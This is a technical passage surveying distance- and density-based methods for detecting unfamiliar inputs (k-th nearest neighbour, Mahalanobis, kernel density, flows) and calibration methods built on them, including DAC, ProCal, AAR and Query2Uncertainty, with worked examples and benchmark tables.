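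Much of the evidence about these measures comes from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag inputs unlike those from the training distribution. Researchers usually set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. This false-positive rate shows whether a measure places unfamiliar inputs further from the training data than familiar ones, but not whether a model's confidence is calibrated.

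### From an input to a distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the procedure that later work mostly follows. The network turns a photograph into the feature vector that enters its last layer, which has 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50. A program normalises this vector by dividing it by its own length, so that the result has length 1. It has already done the same for every training example and stored the results, which form the reference set. It then computes the distance from the new vector to each stored one, sorts the distances and returns the k-th smallest:

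r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z is the normalised feature vector of x, and z_(k) is the k-th closest vector in the reference set.

In an example with two features, the reference set contains the normalised vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8). A new photograph has the feature vector (4, 3), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.8, 0.6). Its distances to the stored vectors are 0.63, 0.36 and 0.28. With k = 2, the nearest-neighbour distance is the second smallest of these, 0.36. Another photograph has the feature vector (−3, 4), which normalises to (−0.6, 0.8). Its distances are 1.79, 1.64 and 1.20, so its nearest-neighbour distance is 1.64.

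The proximity score of Xiong and colleagues, exp(−average distance), uses the distances to all k nearest neighbours instead of only the k-th. The first photograph has an average distance of 0.32 and a proximity of 0.73, and the second has an average distance of 1.42 and a proximity of 0.24. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the scale of the features. If all distances were ten times as long, the two proximities would be 0.04 and 0.0000007. Proximities from different networks are therefore not comparable, although the ranking within one network would stay the same.

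Sun and colleagues found that the k-th distance and the average distance detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well. They prefer the k-th distance because it has a direct link to density. If the k-th neighbour lies at distance r_k, then k of the n stored examples lie within that radius, which gives the estimate

density at x ≈ k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1)),

where m is the number of features and c is a constant. (The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.) With 512 features, a distance that is 1% longer means an estimated density about 160 times lower. This is a good reason to work with distances, or with the logarithm of the density, rather than with the density itself.

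### Kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and flows

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every stored example and adds up the bumps at x:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(z − z_i)

A common choice for K_h is the Gaussian bump, which is proportional to exp(−distance² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h sets the bump's width. In the example above, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives the first photograph 33 times the density of the second. With a bandwidth of 5, the bumps are so wide that the densities differ by only 5%. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the densities differ by a factor of more than 10^29, and the estimate at any point depends almost entirely on the nearest example.

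The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary of them. One computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how examples spread around their class means. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, write the distance to the nearest class as

M(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual spread. If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a difference of 2 from the class mean adds 1 to M(x) in the first feature and 16 in the second.

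This formula models each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for all classes. If a class consists of two separate clusters, such as cars seen from the front and from the side, its mean may lie in the empty space between them. An input at that mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training example is nearby, while its nearest-neighbour distance is large. Sun and colleagues also tested whether their networks' features were normally distributed, and the test rejected normality.

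A normalising flow can fit more complicated shapes. It is a neural network g that maps feature vectors one-to-one onto points with a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the original vector then follows from

log p(z) = log N(g(z)) + log |det J(z)|,

where N is the standard Gaussian density and the determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of g, measures how much g stretches the space around z. With one feature, if g doubles all distances near z, the original examples were packed twice as tightly there as their images are, and the second term adds log 2.

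In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) use flows in detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects for self-driving vehicles. Each candidate object has a vector of 256 features. The researchers fit one flow per class to the vectors of correctly detected training objects, then combine the densities, weighted by how common each class is. Raw log-densities have no natural scale, so the researchers map the range between the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles of the training values onto 0 to 1 and clip everything outside it. As a result, every object below that range gets 0, however far below it is.

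Replacing the flow with a mixture of Gaussians cut the computing time from 8.99 milliseconds to 0.58 and the number of parameters from 2.1 million to 0.7 million. Under distribution shift, it raised the calibration error of the final confidence only slightly, from 7.21% to 7.43% for a camera-based detector and from 6.78% to 7.00% for a laser-based one.

### Why features and not pixels

One could skip the network and measure distances between the photographs themselves, pixel by pixel. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, the average sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but its random variation grows only with √d. If the points have independent Gaussian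 coordinates, the distance between two points typically varies by about half its average when d = 2, by 1.6% when d = 2,048 and by 0.2% when d = 150,528, so in high dimensions the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point.

Real pixels are far from independent, so the loss of contrast is less extreme than this. But pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity in content. Shifting a photograph sideways by ten pixels can change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows, while photographs of a wolf and a husky on the same snow may be close. A trained network's features change little under such shifts and are similar for examples of the same class, so distances between features keep more contrast and reflect content better. However, training may also erase differences that would have revealed an unfamiliar input.

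### Normalisation and the choice of layer

Normalising the features lowered the false-positive rate by 61 percentage points in one of Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Familiar inputs tended to have longer feature vectors, and long vectors lie further apart even when they point in similar directions. Without normalisation, familiar inputs could therefore look more isolated than unfamiliar ones.

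After normalisation, the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a squared distance of 0.08. *OODD* (2025) notes that the two measures therefore lead to the same decisions, and that cosine similarity takes less computation.

Normalising feature vectors removes their length. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (100, 50) become identical, so a normalised distance can't be used to detect an input that differs from the training data only in the length of its feature vector. This matters for the ever larger inputs that Hein and colleagues studied, whose features eventually grow along a fixed direction.

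Normalisation helps the Mahalanobis distance too. With 1,024 features, a Gaussian cloud would consist of vectors of nearly equal length. Müller and Hein found that in several networks the lengths vary far more than that, and that inputs with short feature vectors get small distances whether or not they are familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often have short feature vectors and so pass as familiar. Müller and Hein normalised the features before computing the means and the covariance matrix, and compared the false-positive rates of 44 ImageNet networks, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images. Some of their results, in percent:

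| Network | k-th neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| SwinV2-B transformer | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B16 transformer, "augreg" training | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Contrastive training pulls examples of the same class together in feature space. The normalised version did better than the original on all but three networks. Older evidence instead favoured the k-th neighbour. In 2022, Sun and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 54.7% for the k-th neighbour, also with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used different test images and may have implemented the Mahalanobis method differently. Because the ranking varies so much even within the table, it seems unwise to pick a measure without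 testing it on the network in question.

The features can come from layers other than the last hidden layer. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) take the outputs of several layers, average each over image positions or tokens, and compute a nearest-neighbour distance for each layer. They then combine the distances with weights fitted on held-out data. A few layers received most of the weight, and the logits were never among them. Using every layer didn't necessarily improve calibration, probably because of overfitting. Each extra layer also needs its own reference set and search.

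### How many neighbours, and from which examples

With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image can make an empty region look populated. With a very large k, the nearest neighbours of an input from a small group include examples from outside that group. If a rare disease has 30 training examples and k is 50, even a typical new case will seem isolated.

Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These are 1%, 40% and almost 80% of the training images in an average class, so they don't suggest a simple rule based on class size. Tomani and colleagues adopted these recommendations. When they varied k from 1 to 200, their method improved calibration at every value and worked best at the recommended ones.

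When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10. This is because the density formula above depends on k/n, so dividing both k and n by 100 leaves the expected radius unchanged and only makes the measured radius noisier. The false-positive rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%.

Searching the 1% sample instead of the full reference set greatly reduces memory use and search time. The full set has 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and an exact search compares each input with all of them. The sample takes about 0.1 gigabytes. Classifying an image took 7.04 milliseconds with the softmax confidence alone, 10.31 with a search of the full set and 7.04 with a search of the sample. The Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 milliseconds in the same test, although it stores only about 6 million numbers.

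A small random sample of the training data can miss small groups entirely, which is a problem for calibration in sparse regions. A group with 50 training examples has a 60% chance of having none in a 1% sample. New members of that group would then look unlike anything in the training data, and an average false-positive rate can hide these errors.

The reference set can also consist of examples kept out of training. Xiong and colleagues chose the validation set because it is already available during calibration, but they warn that storing even this set may take too much memory on small devices. Training examples are more numerous, and the network learned from them. But because the network has fitted them, they may sit closer together in feature space than new examples of the same kind. Each one is also its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Anyone studying how accuracy changes with distance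 should therefore use held-out inputs, whichever reference set they search.

### Choosing a bandwidth

In kernel methods, the bandwidth h plays a similar role to k. A standard way to choose h is to maximise the likelihood, which means picking the value that gives the observed examples the highest density. This fails if the same examples are also used to form the density estimate. *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes how the bandwidth then shrinks to zero and the likelihood becomes infinite, because each example lies at the centre of its own kernel. The usual remedy is to leave each example out when estimating the density at its position. A common shortcut is to set the bandwidth as if the data were Gaussian, but this tends to make it too large.

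Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, show that leaving examples out isn't always enough. Their kernels compare predicted probabilities, not features, and they use them to estimate calibration error. For two classes, let p_i be the predicted probability of the positive class for example i and y_i its label, 0 or 1. The estimated frequency of positives near p_i is

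R_i = Σ K_h(p_i, p_j) · y_j / Σ K_h(p_i, p_j), summed over all j other than i.

With many examples, the likelihood is highest when h is so small that R_i is little more than the nearest neighbour's label. The noise in R_i then inflates the estimated calibration error, (R_i − p_i)².

Their alternative, Risk Alignment, splits the expected Brier score into a calibration loss, estimated by (R_i − p_i)², and a remainder, estimated by R_i(1 − R_i). It chooses the bandwidth h that brings the sum of these estimates closest to the observed score, (y_i − p_i)², over all examples. The sum minus the observed score is (1 − 2p_i)(R_i − y_i), so minimising the square of this difference means choosing the bandwidth that best predicts the left-out labels. Predictions near 0 or 1 get the most weight, and predictions of exactly 0.5 get none. An R_i that simply equals its neighbour's label is a poor predictor,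 so the method selects larger bandwidths.

With 20,000 ImageNet examples, the estimate of a small Vision Transformer's squared calibration error, summed over classes, was off by 0.34 with the bandwidth chosen by likelihood, 0.11 with 15 ordinary bins and 0.05 with Risk Alignment. Nobody knows the true error of a real network, so Zhou and colleagues used a Risk Alignment estimate from a larger dataset in its place, which makes the comparison partly circular. Risk Alignment was also more accurate for this kind of error in their tests on artificial data, where the true error is known. For one of the CIFAR-100 networks, however, ordinary bins were closer (off by 0.004, against 0.008 for Risk Alignment).

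Testing each candidate bandwidth requires comparing every pair of examples, or about 200 million pairs for 20,000 examples. The estimates also get worse when the kernel compares whole probability vectors with many classes. A kernel over hundreds of features has the same problem, which Xiong and colleagues avoid by applying kernels only to the pair of confidence and proximity. With features too, a bandwidth that describes the density well may predict errors poorly, so it is probably better to choose the one that best predicts errors on left-out examples.

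### When every measure fails

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared the main measures on identical features. Most of these measures were developed for image classification, but the study tested them on materials. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links, to predict properties such as refractive index. They withheld one family of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, from each training set, then checked whether each measure ranked the withheld materials as less familiar than ordinary test materials. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance.

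Over 264 combinations of task, network and withheld family, the average AUROC was 0.531 for cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour, 0.520 for a normalising flow, 0.518 for kernel density, 0.513 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.512 for distance to the 20th neighbour. All five are close to 0.5, which is chance level, so the choice between measures hardly matters.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same features, using labels that showed which materials had been withheld. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, it reached about 0.60 on average and close to 1 in some cases, so the features contained information that the distances did not capture. For the other three properties it stayed at 0.50, so a better distance formula would probably not have helped.

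The result is less damaging for calibration than it looks, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the network's errors on the withheld family were no larger than on familiar materials, so there was no loss of accuracy for a distance measure to detect. In the other 153, the AUROC tended to be higher when the error increased more, and for the cosine measure the size of that increase explained 45% of the variation in AUROC.

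### A distance is not yet a confidence

The two photographs in the worked example have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.36 and 1.64. These distances don't measure how often the classifier is right at that distance. Rescaling the features would change a proximity of 0.73, so it isn't a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. A density can exceed 1. For example, a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

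An input's distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to whether the classifier will be correct. A blurred photograph may have thousands of close neighbours and still warrant a confidence of only 50%. An isolated input may belong to a class so distinctive that the network almost never gets it wrong. Converting distance into confidence therefore requires a further step, fitted on labelled examples, that combines the distance with the classifier's own scores.

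## Adjusting a trained classifier's confidence by local data density

Ordinary temperature scaling divides every input's logits by the same number, called the temperature. The most direct way to make confidence depend on distance from the training data is to increase the temperature with that distance, so two inputs with identical logits can receive different confidence scores. Another way is to estimate how often the classifier is right at each combination of confidence and proximity to the training data. Neither method changes the trained network.

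### A temperature that rises with distance

In 2023 Tomani and colleagues proposed Density-Aware Calibration (DAC), which divides the logits of an input x by

S(x) = w_0 + w_1·s_1 + … + w_L·s_L.

Here s_l is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training example at layer l of the network. The weights w_1 to w_L can't be negative, because a negative weight would give higher confidence to inputs further from the training data. If they are all zero, only w_0 remains, and DAC becomes ordinary temperature scaling.

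Suppose a network has a single measured layer, with w_0 = 0.5 and w_1 = 5, and an input has the logits 3, 1 and 0. At a distance of 0.1, S is 1, which leaves the confidence at 0.84. The confidence falls to 0.63 at a distance of 0.3, where S is 2, and to 0.48 at 0.7, where S is 4. At a distance of 0.05, S is 0.75, which raises the confidence to 0.92.

To fit the weights, Tomani and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the probabilities and the correct values on the calibration set, summed over all classes. For the logits above, raising S from 1 to 4 increases this loss from 0.04 to 0.41 if the first class is the true one, but reduces it from 1.50 to 0.78 if the second class is. The optimiser therefore gives a layer more weight if wrong predictions are common among the inputs with large distances at that layer. A ResNet-18 has six measured layers and so needs seven fitted numbers.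 The CIFAR experiments used 5,000 calibration images to fit them.

All of these calibration images come from the same source as the training data, so the fit can only capture how accuracy changes with distance among familiar images, and DAC extrapolates to larger distances. This may explain why, when Tomani and colleagues enlarged the calibration set, ECE improved on familiar images but got worse on heavily corrupted ones. They attribute this to overfitting to the familiar data.

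DAC is meant to be used before another post-hoc method, such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which then applies its usual correction to DAC's rescaled logits.

### A ceiling on the correction

DAC normalises the features before measuring distances. If this gives every feature vector a length of 1, as in the nearest-neighbour procedure of Sun and colleagues, two vectors can be at most 2 apart. S(x) then can't exceed w_0 + 2·(w_1 + … + w_L), however unusual the input is. If the features come from rectified linear units, they are never negative, and the largest possible distance is √2.

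Because S has a ceiling, DAC can't prevent the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues described. In the earlier network with one input x, the training cats lie between 0 and 1, and the logit for "cat" keeps rising by 0.1 per unit above 1. The network's three internal features are max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x). After normalisation, every training cat has the feature vector (1, 0, 0), while an input with a very large x has a vector close to (0.71, 0.71, 0). As x grows, the distance between these vectors levels off at 0.77.

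With w_0 = 1 and w_1 = 4, the results are as follows:

| x | Logit for "cat" | Distance | S | Confidence without DAC | Confidence with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.72 | 3.88 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 101 | 12 | 0.76 | 4.04 | 0.99999 | 0.95 |
| 1,001 | 102 | 0.76 | 4.06 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

DAC works well at x = 11 but fails at x = 1,001. Because of the ceiling, DAC does not guarantee low confidence far from the data, though the ceiling probably matters less for photographs, whose pixel values are limited.

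### Results on corrupted photographs

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on CIFAR and ImageNet photographs with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. They combined it with five post-hoc methods on 12 pairs of network and dataset. Some of the ECE figures, in percent and averaged over all corruptions and all severities, including uncorrupted images:

| Data and network | Post-hoc method | Alone | With DAC |
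|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | Temperature scaling | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | Temperature scaling | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | DIA | 11.02 | 15.01 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | Temperature scaling | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ImageNet, Xception | Temperature scaling | 8.81 | 8.79 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | Mix of three temperatures | 3.72 | 3.34 |

DIA is a small neural network that transforms the logits without changing their order. DenseNet121 with DIA was the only one of the 60 combinations in which DAC raised the ECE. Its Brier score also got worse, from 0.631 to 0.646. DIA has many more parameters than the other methods, so it may have overfitted to the rescaled logits, but nobody has tested this explanation.

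The size of the gain depends on the network. When used with temperature scaling, DAC removed almost half of VGG16's calibration error but almost none of DenseNet121's or Xception's. The Vision Transformer, ViT-B, had an ECE of 3.78% without correction. Temperature scaling raised this to 4.23%, and adding DAC lowered it to 3.80%, so the combination was no better than no correction. DAC clearly improved ViT-B's calibration only when combined with more flexible post-hoc methods.

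The NLL results are less favourable. Combined with a multi-class version of isotonic regression, DAC lowered the ECE in all 12 cases but raised the NLL in nine of them. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, for example, ECE fell from 5.20% to 3.50% while NLL rose from 2.47 to 2.56. Confidence matched accuracy better on average, but the average log-probability of the true class fell.

On uncorrupted images, adding DAC to temperature scaling changed ECE by between −0.42 and +0.47 percentage points for six networks examined in more detail. DAC's running time is also modest. With a DenseNet169 on ImageNet, it took 37 milliseconds per image, compared with 34 for the mix of three temperatures and 38 for DIA.

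Tomani and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs of objects from 200 classes not in ImageNet. Every prediction on these is wrong, so confidence should be low. With DAC, the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images by their confidence rose from 0.849 to 0.855 for a DenseNet169 with temperature scaling, and from 0.785 to 0.828 for BiT-M. However, BiT-M had been pre-trained on a larger image collection, which may have contained some of the supposedly unknown classes.

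### Accuracy as a function of confidence and proximity

ProCal, which Xiong and colleagues designed to remove proximity bias, estimates the probability that a prediction is correct given its confidence p and the input's proximity d. It doesn't rescale logits, and p may already be the output of another calibration method.

The version for continuous confidences, Density-Ratio Calibration, starts from Bayes' rule:

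P(correct | p, d) = f(p, d | correct) · P(correct) / f(p, d)

The function f(p, d | correct) is the density of correct predictions at this combination of confidence and proximity. The density of all predictions is the sum over the correct and the wrong ones:

f(p, d) = f(p, d | correct) · P(correct) + f(p, d | wrong) · P(wrong)

Substituting this and dividing the numerator and the denominator by P(correct) gives

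P(correct | p, d) = f(p, d | correct) / [f(p, d | correct) + γ · f(p, d | wrong)],

where γ is the number of wrong predictions in the calibration set divided by the number of correct ones. (One sentence in the paper describes this ratio the other way round, but the formula and the pseudocode agree on wrong divided by correct.)

Suppose a classifier is right on 8,000 of 10,000 calibration images, so γ, the ratio of wrong to correct predictions, is 0.25. Two new images both have a confidence of 0.9. The first is in a dense region, where the density of correct predictions is 6 and that of wrong ones is 2, so its corrected confidence is 6 / (6 + 0.25 × 2) = 0.92. The second is in a sparse region, where the densities are 0.5 and 1, so its corrected confidence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.67. If γ were instead the ratio of correct to wrong predictions, it would be 4, and the corrected confidences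 would be 0.43 and 0.11.

Xiong and colleagues estimate both densities with Gaussian kernels. A few thousand examples are enough for this in two dimensions. They set the bandwidth with the rule 1.06·σ·n^(−1/5), which is designed for Gaussian data, although confidences usually cluster near 1. With 20,000 correct predictions and a standard deviation of 0.2, the bandwidth is 0.03, which blurs the difference between confidences of 0.97 and 0.99.

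ProCal has a ceiling similar to DAC's. Proximity is exp(−average distance), so average distances of 10 and 100 both give a proximity of practically zero. Beyond a certain distance, ProCal assigns the same corrected confidence to all inputs with the same original confidence. The corrected confidence depends on how the classifier performed on the most isolated calibration examples, which may have been much easier to classify than the new input.

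### Shifting the confidence of whole bins

Some calibration methods, including histogram binning and isotonic regression, give many inputs exactly the same confidence, which makes a smooth density a poor description of their output. For these, ProCal has a second version called Bin-Mean-Shift. It sorts the calibration examples into bins by confidence and proximity together, then corrects each new confidence by

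p_new = p + λ × (accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin),

with λ = 0.5. Suppose a bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.65. The shift is 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.10, so a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.70. Histogram binning would instead replace both with 0.65.

It may seem odd to make only half of the necessary correction. The reason is that the measured gap is partly noise. If the true gap is g and its sampling error has a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error after the correction is

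(1 − λ)²·g² + λ²·s²,

which is smallest at λ = g² / (g² + s²). In a bin with 40 examples and an accuracy of 0.65, s is about 0.075. For a true gap of 0.20, the best λ is 0.88. For a true gap of 0.02, it is 0.07. A fixed λ of 0.5 is only ideal when the gap and the noise are equally large, so it corrects too little where the miscalibration is serious and too much where the confidence was already nearly right.

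Xiong and colleagues prove that, for two classes and with enough data, Bin-Mean-Shift with the full correction (λ = 1) lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence in the bins. By the same algebra, halving the correction to λ = 0.5 achieves 1 − 0.5² = 75% of that reduction. The theorem doesn't cover small bins, where noise can make the score worse, or data from a different source.

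### How much proximity adds to ProCal's results

iNaturalist 2021 is a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi in which some species have far more examples than others. On this dataset, Xiong and colleagues corrected a ResNet-50 with 50,000 calibration images and tested it on another 50,000. Results in percent, where PIECE is the version of ECE that separates inputs by proximity:

| Starting confidence | ECE before | ECE with ProCal | PIECE before | PIECE with ProCal |
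|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.85 | 0.78 | 4.91 | 1.51 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.03 | 0.70 | 2.34 | 1.43 |
| Isotonic regression (multi-class version) | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Most of the fall from 4.85% to 0.78% has a simpler explanation than the use of proximity. Density-Ratio Calibration also corrects the confidence itself very flexibly, so it would improve ECE even if proximity carried no information. Isotonic regression, which ignores proximity, already lowers ECE to 1.05% and PIECE to 1.63%. A fair test would compare the density ratio with and without proximity.

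Little measurable error also remains. PIECE is computed over 150 cells of about 333 test images each, so chance alone would produce an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.3 points at 90% accuracy and 1.7 points at 80%. The remaining PIECE of about 1.5% may be mostly noise.

Adjusting for proximity helped more on ImageNet. Bin-Mean-Shift lowered an MLP-Mixer's PIECE from 3.39% to 2.21% after isotonic regression, and its ECE from 1.11% to 0.93%. Across the 504 ImageNet models, ProCal moved the bias index much closer to zero than temperature scaling did.

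But after isotonic regression, Bin-Mean-Shift also made several results worse:

| Test | Type of isotonic regression | ECE before and after | PIECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sorted by topic (Yahoo) | One class at a time | 0.64 → 0.84 | 2.08 → 1.75 |
| Sentence pairs from new sources (MultiNLI) | One class at a time | 0.88 → 1.43 | 2.46 → 2.61 |
| Sentence pairs from new sources (MultiNLI) | Multi-class | 0.71 → 1.03 | 2.58 → 2.35 |
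| ImageNet with rare classes | One class at a time | 8.05 → 8.58 | 8.86 → 9.37 |
| ImageNet sketches | Multi-class | 0.28 → 1.22 | 4.24 → 2.73 |

In most of these cases, isotonic regression had already removed nearly all of the overall error. The error left in each bin was small and noisy, so a fixed λ of 0.5 corrected too much. For the sketches, the ECE was only 0.28% because large errors in dense and sparse regions cancelled out. Bin-Mean-Shift reduced those errors, but the ECE rose because they no longer cancelled as completely. Its result is still better for anyone who cares about individual predictions.

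Simply adding neighbour information to a flexible method doesn't reliably improve calibration either. Xiong and colleagues also tested a variant of parameterised temperature scaling that uses nearest neighbours. On iNaturalist, the variant lowered ECE from 4.86% to 2.97%. On ImageNet, it raised ECE for all four networks with detailed results, for example from 2.22% to 4.41% for a ResNet-50.

### Corrections that depend on atypicality and class

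Yuksekgonul and colleagues use their atypicality score a, which is high when an input would be improbable under every class. Their method, atypicality-aware recalibration (AAR), computes a new score for each class y and applies the softmax to the results:

new score of y = φ(a) · log P(y | x) + b_y, with φ(a) = c_0 + c_1·a + c_2·a²

The factor φ(a) acts as an inverse temperature. When it is close to 1, the model's probabilities count almost fully. When it is close to 0, the output depends almost entirely on the class terms b_y, which are the same for every input. AAR therefore moves from the model's prediction towards a fixed set of class probabilities as inputs become less typical. It has three parameters for φ and one for each class, or 1,003 for ImageNet, all fitted by minimising the NLL on the calibration set.

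The class terms can change the prediction. Suppose a skin classifier gives a lesion a 0.6 probability of being benign and a 0.4 probability of being malignant, and b is 0 for benign and 0.3 for malignant. If the lesion is typical and φ is 1, the prediction stays benign, with a confidence of 0.53. If the lesion is atypical and φ is 0.5, the prediction becomes malignant, with a confidence of 0.52.

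On ordinary datasets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared AAR with temperature scaling and with AdaTS, which computes a temperature for each input from its features but uses a network with millions of parameters. The ECE in percent, with the most typical fifth of the inputs before the slash and the most atypical fifth after it:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | AdaTS | AAR |
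|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.7 / 5.4 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.1 / 7.8 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 1.7 / 4.7 | 1.8 / 3.1 |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 0.5 / 6.5 | 1.3 / 2.8 | 0.6 / 2.1 | 0.6 / 2.3 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 / 14.2 | 0.9 / 7.3 | 0.3 / 4.6 | 0.1 / 4.1 |

The ResNet-18 is a good illustration of what a single temperature does. It improves the atypical inputs by making the typical ones worse, and both groups end up with an error of a little over 3%. AAR improves the atypical inputs without this cost. (Each ImageNet figure covers 5,000 images, so chance probably accounts for about one percentage point of it.)

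AAR also raised accuracy on datasets with very unequal classes, from 44% to 50% on one version of ImageNet and from 30% to 38% on a collection of photographs of places. I would otherwise be careful about crediting atypicality with these gains, but the calibration and test sets had equal numbers of each class while the training sets did not, which settles part of the question.

The class terms b_y can correct for that difference even if φ is constant. When the network's training had already compensated for the unequal classes, accuracy rose only from 47% to 48%.

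The same caution applies to a test on skin lesions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared AAR, which had no information about skin tone, with a separate temperature for each group of skin tones. The group with the lowest accuracy reached 69% with AAR, while the best group reached 63% with separate temperatures. A temperature can't change predictions, so it couldn't have raised accuracy. The calibration comparison is fairer. AAR's worst group had an ECE of 7.2%, close to the 6.2% of the best group under the alternatives. One reason may be that the group with the darkest skin had just 555 calibration images for fitting its temperature, whereas AAR fits its numbers on all groups together.

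The quadratic φ is risky far from the calibration data. Suppose the fit gives φ(a) = 1 − 0.3a + 0.03a², and most calibration inputs have an atypicality a between 0 and 5. Over that range φ falls from 1 to 0.25, as intended. But it is back at 1 when a = 10, and at a = 15 it reaches 3.25, which makes the classifier much more confident than it was before the adjustment. If c_2 is negative, φ eventually drops below zero and reverses the model's ranking of the classes. Holding φ constant beyond the range of the calibration data would avoid both problems.

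### Bounded corrections in object detectors

Beemelmanns and colleagues limit the correction on purpose. For each object that a vehicle's detector finds, their Query2Uncertainty method, from May 2026, computes z, the number of standard deviations by which the object's log-density lies above the calibration average. The temperature is then

T(x) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · z)).

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.2 the temperature can rise or fall by at most 20%. The fit sets s, which is negative if sparse regions need higher temperatures. With T = 1 and a logit of 3, a detector that scores each class separately has a confidence of 0.95. The adjustment can lower this to at most 0.92 or raise it to at most 0.98, so even an object unlike anything in the training data would keep a confidence of about 0.92 or more.

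The Platt version applies the same kind of bounded factor to the slope and the offset of the curve. The isotonic version fits a step function to a weighted sum of the confidence and z. With weights of 1 and 0.1, an object with a confidence of 0.8 and z = −2 gets the same corrected confidence as one with a confidence of 0.6 and average density. The isotonic version can make larger corrections than the 20% limit allows.

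The researchers measured a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object. They fitted a separate correction for each class of object. Errors in percent, without density and then with it:

| Test | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, familiar data | 5.31 → 5.77 | 4.00 → 3.90 | 3.00 → 2.96 |
| Laser, familiar data | 7.82 → 7.35 | 2.31 → 2.22 | 1.87 → 1.84 |
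| Camera, corrupted data | 10.27 → 9.66 | 7.99 → 7.77 | 7.45 → 7.21 |
| Laser, corrupted data | 13.36 → 13.02 | 7.04 → 6.78 | 7.08 → 6.90 |
| Camera, trained in Boston and tested in Singapore | 8.51 → 7.99 | 6.34 → 5.79 | 5.14 → 3.65 |

Most of these gains are small compared with the gain from choosing a better curve. On corrupted camera data, switching from temperature scaling to isotonic regression reduces error by 2.8 points, and adding density reduces it by another 0.2 points. The Singapore test with isotonic regression is the clear exception.

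The results also varied widely by type of shift. For the camera-based detector, the density-aware Platt version was worse than ordinary Platt scaling under snow, fog, motion blur and excess brightness. It did better only in darkness, where the figure fell from 8.89% to 6.97%, and that gain alone improved the average. The isotonic version was worse under fog for both detectors, rising from 5.95% to 6.85% for the camera and from 6.36% to 7.04% for the laser. Using density seems to help with some kinds of shift and hurt with others, and users rarely know in advance which kind they will meet.

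The 20% limit is probably not the main reason for the small gains. When Beemelmanns and colleagues doubled γ to 0.4, the temperature version's error on corrupted data rose from 9.66% to 9.72% for the camera and fell from 13.02% to 12.75% for the laser.

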